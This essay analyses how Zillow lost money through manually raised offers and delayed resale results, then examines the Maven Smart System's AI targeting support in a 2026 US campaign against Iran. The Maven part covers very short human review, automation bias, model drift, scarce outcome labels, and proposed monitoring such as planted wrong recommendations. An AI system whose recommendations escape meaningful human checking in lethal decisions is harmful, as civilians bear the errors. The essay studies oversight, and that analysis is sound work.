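On 18 October Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Bloomberg reported two weeks later that the company was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. The next day Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its workforce.

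Zillow also wrote down its unsold homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 per home, reducing their recorded value to what it expected to receive after selling costs. The write-down was a forecast, and its next forecast may have been too pessimistic. Zillow expected another $240–265 million of losses in the last quarter, but write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million, only about $104 million more than the November figure. Some losses may instead have been recorded when homes were sold.

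### Higher offers and weaker checks

Zillow's finance chief confirmed on the November call that the company had decided to buy homes faster after a good first quarter, when its models were not keeping up with rising prices. In August, Zillow (2021) had told investors that it was "testing price elasticity" and that more sellers accepted as it improved its offers.

The figures for the increases come from former employees quoted anonymously in the lawsuit. They describe "Project Ketchup", in which managers added "overlays" to the prices recommended by the algorithm and analysts. From about the start of June until August 2021, these overlays allegedly raised offers by an average of 4–8% across all markets. Several employees said Zillow was paying up to $100,000 more per home.

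The judge had to assume these allegations were true when deciding whether the case could continue. No jury has tested them yet, and Law360 reports the trial is set for September 2027. Zillow acknowledges that it didn't rely only on its algorithms, but argues that overlays were no different from other adjustments to its pricing models.

An overlay can cancel an analyst's correction. Suppose the algorithm values a home at $400,000, and an analyst who notices a damp basement lowers this by 3%, to $388,000. A 6% overlay then raises the offer to about $411,000, which is about $11,000 above the algorithm's original valuation. Counting analysts' overrides would not detect this. It is unclear from the rulings how often analysts changed prices, or whether their override rate fell, but their corrections had less effect.

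The overlay was also an override, applied to every home in the same direction. It could correct a model that undervalued all homes by a similar amount, but it could not identify which homes were overpriced. The finance chief said price growth slowed significantly in the second half of the year. Zillow was therefore correcting for earlier forecasts that had been too low, and on far more homes, just as forecasts became more likely to be too high.

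### Growth before the results arrive

The label delay causes larger losses when purchases are growing. Suppose a company buys 1,000 homes in the first month, increases its purchases by 25% each month and sells its first homes after four months. By then it has bought about 5,770 homes (1,000 + 1,250 + 1,563 + 1,953) without learning what any of them will sell for. If it overpaid by $20,000 for each home, it has already lost about $115 million.

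The table compares this company with one that buys 1,000 homes every month. It assumes that every home sells after exactly four months.

| End of month | Steady purchases: bought | Steady purchases: sold | Growing purchases: bought | Growing purchases: sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | 0 | 5,766 | 0 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 4,000 (50%) | 19,842 | 5,766 (29%) |
| 12 | 12,000 | 8,000 (67%) | 54,208 | 19,842 (37%) |

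If a company buys homes at a steady rate, the share with a known result approaches 100%. When purchases grow by a fraction *g* each month and results take *L* months to arrive, the share approaches 1 / (1 + *g*)^*L*. With 25% monthly growth and a four-month delay, that is 1 / 1.25⁴, or 41%, so while that growth continues, the company will lack results for most of the homes it has bought.

Zillow's purchases grew by about 37% a month between the second and third quarters, if the growth was steady. Zillow had owned the homes it sold in the third quarter for an average of 74 days, so it had typically bought them around the start of June, when the overlays were allegedly just beginning. It could therefore report an average gain of $7,081 per home sold, after interest, in the same quarter as the $304 million write-down. Zillow called this average return one of management's main measures for investment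 decisions, but it mostly reflected prices paid before the company's buying peaked.

Grouping homes by month of purchase would have been more useful than grouping them by month of sale. Even then, the first homes to sell might have been the easiest to sell, so the early results could have looked too good.

### Sellers' acceptance as a warning sign

Homeowners accept or reject an offer long before the resale price is known. Their answers can reveal that an offer is too low but not that it is too high, because owners have no reason to reject an overpayment. Mind Matters (2021) argues that Zillow lost money because its algorithms couldn't account for everything that homeowners and estate agents know.

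Suppose Zillow makes offers on 1,000 homes worth $400,000 each, and its errors cancel out on average. Owners accept 2% of offers that are $20,000 too low, 8% of accurate offers, 24% of offers that are $20,000 too high and 40% of offers that are $40,000 too high. The table shows what happens when Zillow adds $20,000 to every offer.

| Offer before the increase | Homes | Bought without the increase | Bought with the increase |
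|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 too low | 200 | 4 | 16 |
| Right | 600 | 48 | 144 |
| $20,000 too high | 200 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 240 |
| Average overpayment | | $8,800 | $25,300 |

Even without the increase, Zillow overpays by 2.2% on the homes it buys, although its offers are right on average. With the increase, the acceptance rate rises from 10% to 24% and the total overpayment grows almost sevenfold. The company would see the higher acceptance rate within days or weeks.

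Zillow said in November that about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer had accepted one, but this figure covers the whole life of the business. Inman (2021) reported that in August Zillow's chief executive had presented sellers' interest as good news, saying that the service was attractive "even in this sizzling-hot seller's market". The hot market was a reason to be suspicious of that interest, because homes were typically selling within about a week and owners had less need than usual for a quick cash buyer.

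Acceptance can also rise because the service has improved or a competitor has withdrawn. Zillow argues in court that there is no evidence it created demand with high offers rather than responding to existing demand. It could have told these explanations apart by leaving the overlay off a random share of offers. That would have shown how many extra sellers the higher price attracted, but not whether their homes would resell at a profit.

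### Four explanations for the losses

Zillow's chief executive blamed an unpredictable market, and an outside economist quoted in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* said that "COVID broke our models". Industry-wide results give this some support. The median markup on homes bought and sold by all iBuyers, including Zillow, fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third, according to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*. But Zillow made more than a third of iBuyer purchases that quarter, so its own high offers may have contributed to the fall.

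The market doesn't explain why Zillow expanded so much faster than its competitors. Zillow's purchases rose by 154% from the second quarter to the third, while those of the rest of the group, which includes Opendoor and Offerpad, rose by 57%, from 11,223 to 17,564. The group's total, including Zillow, was 15,028 in the second quarter, according to a press release carried by ChartExchange, and 27,244 in the third, according to Zillow's report. These combined figures can't show how well Opendoor alone priced its homes, but they show that Zillow increased its risk much faster than its competitors just before price growth slowed.

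Sellers' preference for overpriced offers can't explain the sudden change by itself, because it had existed since 2018. Fast-rising prices may have hidden its effect in early 2021, and higher offers would have made that effect worse.

Renovation delays probably account for little of the write-down of $31,000 per home. Holding a home for the average 74 days cost about $4,500, including interest, so doubling that time would add only about another $4,500. The investors say Zillow caused many of the delays itself by asking contractors to do more work for less money, until some refused jobs. Zillow's average renovation cost on homes sold fell from $13,772 in the third quarter of 2020 to $7,369 a year later. This fits their claim, but Zillow may also have done less work on each home.

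The decision to bid higher fits the timing and the jump in purchases. The write-down was about 7.5% of what the unsold homes had cost, and the alleged overlays were 4–8%, so they could account for anywhere from about half of the write-down to all of it. This is a rough upper range, because part of each overlay may have corrected an estimate that was too low. The most likely explanation is that Zillow deliberately raised its offers, and then home prices stopped rising fast enough for it to recover the money.

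### What could have warned Zillow earlier

The most direct check would have been an independent appraisal of a random sample of homes, by appraisers who had not seen the Zestimate or the offer. If the difference between offer and appraisal has a standard deviation of 6% across homes, 100 appraisals would estimate the average difference to within about 1.2 percentage points, which is enough to detect a 4% overlay.

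Later sale prices are not a fully independent check on the algorithm's estimates. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) argues that buyers and sellers use the published estimates when they agree on a price. Sale prices then partly reflect the estimates, which makes the algorithm overconfident about its accuracy.

Zillow could also have tracked the average size and direction of all corrections, including overlays. As with loan officers' overrides, a count alone would not show whether the corrections mostly raised or lowered prices.

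The next evidence would have come when each home went on sale, because Zillow could compare the asking price with what it had paid. Outsiders could make the same comparison. On 31 October the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow was listing many homes for less than their purchase price, according to *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a later ruling in the same case.

These warnings are easier to pick out now that the losses are known. In spring 2021, Zillow could have read the same measurements as a sign that its offers were too low, since it was missing its purchase targets and earning far more per home than it intended. Raising offers was a reasonable response. If prices had kept rising as fast as in May, Zillow might have recovered the cost of the overlays, and higher acceptance would have looked like success. An appraisal of a home's current value could not have predicted the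 slowdown.

By July, Zillow could have known that it was paying more than its models recommended, that more sellers were accepting, and that it had almost no resale results for homes bought at the new prices. This was a good reason to limit the higher offers to perhaps a tenth of homes until enough of those homes had resold. Zillow would have bought fewer homes that summer, but it would have had a comparison group and risked much less money.

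## Military targeting support at high speed

Zillow eventually learned what each home was worth by selling it, but a military that strikes a building may never learn so clearly whether the recommendation to strike was right, even if it strikes hundreds in a day. In its 2026 air campaign against Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that identifies possible targets and helps staff plan strikes, while people decide whether to attack. A wrong recommendation here is one to strike something that isn't a lawful military target.

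### From detection to strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video, because drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. The data company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines video with satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the steps in the Pentagon's public demonstrations:

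1. An image-recognition model finds a possible target and draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen.
2. The user checks the label and selects the target.
3. The software compares the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user chooses one and orders the strike.
5. Drones or satellites show the user the effects.

Language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude so far, let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English.

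According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US military doctrine requires people to make further checks before a commander may approve a strike. Staff must positively identify the target, estimate the harm to civilians, weigh that harm against military necessity, and get a legal review.

### Official and press accounts of the Iran campaign

The campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. At a briefing two days later, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Iran Watch's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). The Department of War's article on the briefing, *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026), does not mention AI.

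Officials later confirmed the use of AI. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name any system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). In May the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Stanley, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". The strikes took place over 38 days.

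The Decoder summarises two press reports that give more detail about what the software did. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to the Guardian, it also recommends weapons and evaluates the legal grounds for a strike. Kane and Chaudhry write that the military used Claude, through Maven, to generate roughly 1,000 targets in the first day. The official statements don't support this, because Caine gave the number of targets struck but not the number the software had proposed. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

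O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that a strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites media reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Kane and Chaudhry think the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a distinct AI error. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November, so there was no official finding that AI contributed.

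### Review time per target

A day has 86,400 seconds. If a single team, or review line, examined the first day's 1,000 targets one after another, it would have 86 seconds for each. Ten review lines working in parallel would have about 14 minutes for each:

time per target = review lines × 86,400 seconds / targets per day

The table applies this to other speeds. The figure of 5,000 targets a day comes from an official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, according to the book review *Point, click, destroy* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry report the goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

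| Speed | Targets per day | One review line | Ten review lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day in Iran | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Capacity with language models | 5,000 | 17 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Goal of 1,000 decisions an hour | 24,000 | 4 seconds | 36 seconds |

These are averages, not measured review times. Stanley's testimony doesn't give the number of reviewers, so the actual review times for Iran could be much longer or shorter.

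The calculation also leaves out preparation. Caine said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning, and that hundreds of the targets were pre-planned. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 targets were ready and needed only a two-minute check on the day. Ten review lines have a total of 14,400 minutes a day, which would leave 33 minutes for each of the other 400. However, a target that staff examined carefully two years ago may have changed since, and a two-minute check could easily miss a building's new use.

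Reviewing in several stages also gives each target more review time. If identification, civilian harm and legal review each have ten review lines, a target gets 43 minutes in total. How much this helps depends on whether the stages catch different mistakes. If each stage catches 60% of the wrong targets that reach it, about 6% get through all three. But if all three stages rely on the same outdated database, the second and third may catch nothing that the first missed, in which case 40% get through.

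But staff also spend time on targets they reject. If they review two candidates for every one that forces strike, the time per candidate is half the figure in the table.

### Whether speed leaves more time for judgement

Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, said that before such software, people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software gathered the data, they could spend far more time on judgement. Stanley similarly argues in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) that machines should process data quickly while people consider the context and the law, and that each can catch the other's mistakes.

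Speed can also prevent a mistake directly. In one case from Manson's book, US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. Maven detected him in less than a second when the military tested it on the same video.

Suppose an analyst spends 97 minutes gathering information on each target and three minutes judging it, and software cuts the gathering to seven minutes. Whether the analyst then has more time to think depends on how many targets commanders ask for.

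| Number of targets | Time per target | Time left for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 100 minutes | 93 minutes |
| Ten times as many | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Twelve times as many | 8.3 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. With the invented figures above, an increase that large would use up all the time saved.

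A military can also use the time saved to reduce staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. If those 2,000 spent 3% of their time on analysis, as Cukor's figure would imply, their analysis equaled the full-time work of 60 people, more time than 20 people could spend even if they did nothing else. Cukor's figure was a rough remark, not a measurement of that group, but the comparison suggests that the time saved did not all go into longer deliberation.

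Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, says operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence, and he expects mistakes as a result. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who describes agreeing with Maven's detections in quick succession, "Accept. Accept. Accept." The detections may all have been right, or the officer may have stopped checking them, and an override rate close to zero would fit either explanation. Automation bias, which experiments have found in physicians, makes the second a real possibility.

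The evidence that Maven speeds up targeting is much stronger than the evidence about its effect on judgement, which consists mainly of anecdotes and expert opinion. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but reports no measurement of it. The military could get better evidence from exercises in which teams review the same proposed targets, some of them incorrect, at different speeds.

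### Lavender

The best-known claims about very short reviews concern Lavender, an Israeli system. Kane and Chaudhry summarise a +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that Lavender flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that 10% of the flags were wrong, and reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision.

The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. In its reply to the original reports in 2024, it said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

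If the reported figures are right, Lavender wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. The average error rate doesn't identify them, so a reviewer still has to look for evidence in each case. The rate could change if the military lowered the threshold for a flag or applied the system to a different group.

Longer reviews would have been feasible. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take one person about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they take about 6,170 hours, which 26 people could complete in a month of eight-hour days. A shortage of staff is therefore not a convincing reason to spend only 20 seconds on each review, though even ten minutes might be too little to establish who somebody is.

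### Jungle, snow and fewer real targets

In tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time and human analysts 84% of the time, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting. Kane and Chaudhry date these figures to 2024 and note that no newer public comparison exists, so Maven may have improved a great deal since.

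If the 60% is the share of objects that Maven found, an analyst who checks only the yellow boxes can reject false detections but will miss the other 40% of objects. They would work faster than an analyst who searches the whole image, but would find fewer objects.

Maven's training images came largely from deserts, and its accuracy fell elsewhere. According to Manson's book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The models also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, though the review gives no percentage for either. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the team collected more satellite images and had the models retrained overnight.

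Even long after this, Maven made ten false detections per square kilometre in Ukraine. In an area of 20 by 20 kilometres, that is 4,000 false detections. An analyst who needed ten seconds to dismiss each one would spend 11 hours on them.

A military can prepare for this kind of drift better than most users, because it usually knows when it is moving to new terrain. It could test the model on 50 labelled images from the new area before relying on it. If the model's true success rate there were still 70%, the measured rate would have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. A measured rate of 30% would be about six standard deviations below 70%, too far to be explained by chance.

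The campaign itself can also cause drift by destroying the real targets. Suppose an area has 1,000 missile launchers and 19,000 other vehicles, and the model flags 80% of the launchers and 1% of the other vehicles. After forces destroy 900 launchers, the results change as follows:

| | At the start | After 900 launchers are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 190 | 190 |
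| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 30% |

As with the readmission alerts, most flags are now wrong although the model works as before. A commander who still expected the same number of strikes each day would pressure reviewers to accept worse candidates. This may be a practical concern in Iran. O'Connor cites an Axios report that Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

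### Why outcome labels are scarce and biased

After a strike, drone footage may show that a building has collapsed, but it often can't show who was inside or what they were doing. The military may therefore know that it hit the intended building without knowing whether the building was a proper target. Investigators may not be able to visit enemy territory to find out.

The strikes that investigators do examine may also be unusual. Suppose 50 of 1,000 strikes hit wrong targets, a true error rate of 5%. The measured rate depends heavily on which strikes they choose:

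| Strikes examined | Number | Wrong targets found | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with clear video afterwards | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Those that led to a complaint | 40 | 25 | 63% |
| A random sample | 300 | About 15 | About 5% |

With a random sample of 300 strikes, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, assuming investigators can reach the right conclusion about every strike. They should report unclear cases separately and not count them as correct.

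Official findings can also be disputed or unavailable. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US strike in Syria in which two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor told reporters that the men were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

Labels for rejected targets are even scarcer. If reviewers reject a real missile launcher, the military may discover the mistake only when the launcher fires. If they correctly reject a civilian truck, nothing may happen later to confirm it. Without labels for rejected targets, a military can't calculate the share of real targets it catches or tell whether its reviewers are too cautious. Banks have a similar problem with loan applicants they refuse.

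The reviewers' own decisions can't replace these labels. As with radiologists' reports, the software would appear to improve when people checked it less carefully.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine made the decision. This seems right about monitoring, because without later checks neither supporters nor critics of Maven can show how it has affected the error rate.

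### Proposed and required monitoring

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders define when and where staff may use a decision-support system, and that operators of systems involved in lethal force pass an exam. It also recommends that units be recertified regularly, share performance data with analysts and testers, and each have a responsible AI officer. This officer would record software faults and user mistakes, much as the armed forces already record accidents.

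These measures would help a unit learn from known mistakes, but incident records alone can't give an error rate because they leave out mistakes nobody noticed. The officer would also need to arrange checks of randomly chosen strikes and rejected targets.

US policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Manson calls this wording vague, and the policy doesn't set a minimum review time. More recent policy puts more emphasis on speed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for adopting the newest models within 30 days of their release. It also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable, controllable systems and standard testing methods, but it didn't name an office to ensure reliability or provide money for that work.

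The Pentagon's independent testing office lost about half its staff in 2025 and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress authorised a protected testing environment, an evaluation team and a committee on AI oversight. Kane and Chaudhry write that, as of August 2026, the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. The Pentagon gives a more favourable account. Stanley says his office tests its algorithms diligently, but he has not published results that would let outsiders judge.

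Kane and Chaudhry want independent centres to compare each new model with human analysts on classified data, and to measure how carefully operators check recommendations at wartime speed. Testers could measure this by planting wrong recommendations in exercises, where nobody can act on them. Repeated tests are especially important because the language model in Maven may soon change. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

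Another proposal would adjust the workload to what people can handle. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes software designed for submarine crews who receive too many cybersecurity alerts. The software estimates how busy the crew is from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels, and hides less important alerts when the crew is busy. It keeps the hidden alerts for later audit and regularly makes the operator review a sample. Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested whether these data predict how well people review alerts.

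In targeting, a simpler version would limit the number of candidates each reviewer receives per hour. Candidates above the limit would wait for review, and nobody could approve them without one. The military would lose some targets that moved in the meantime, but it could record how many and decide whether it needed more reviewers.
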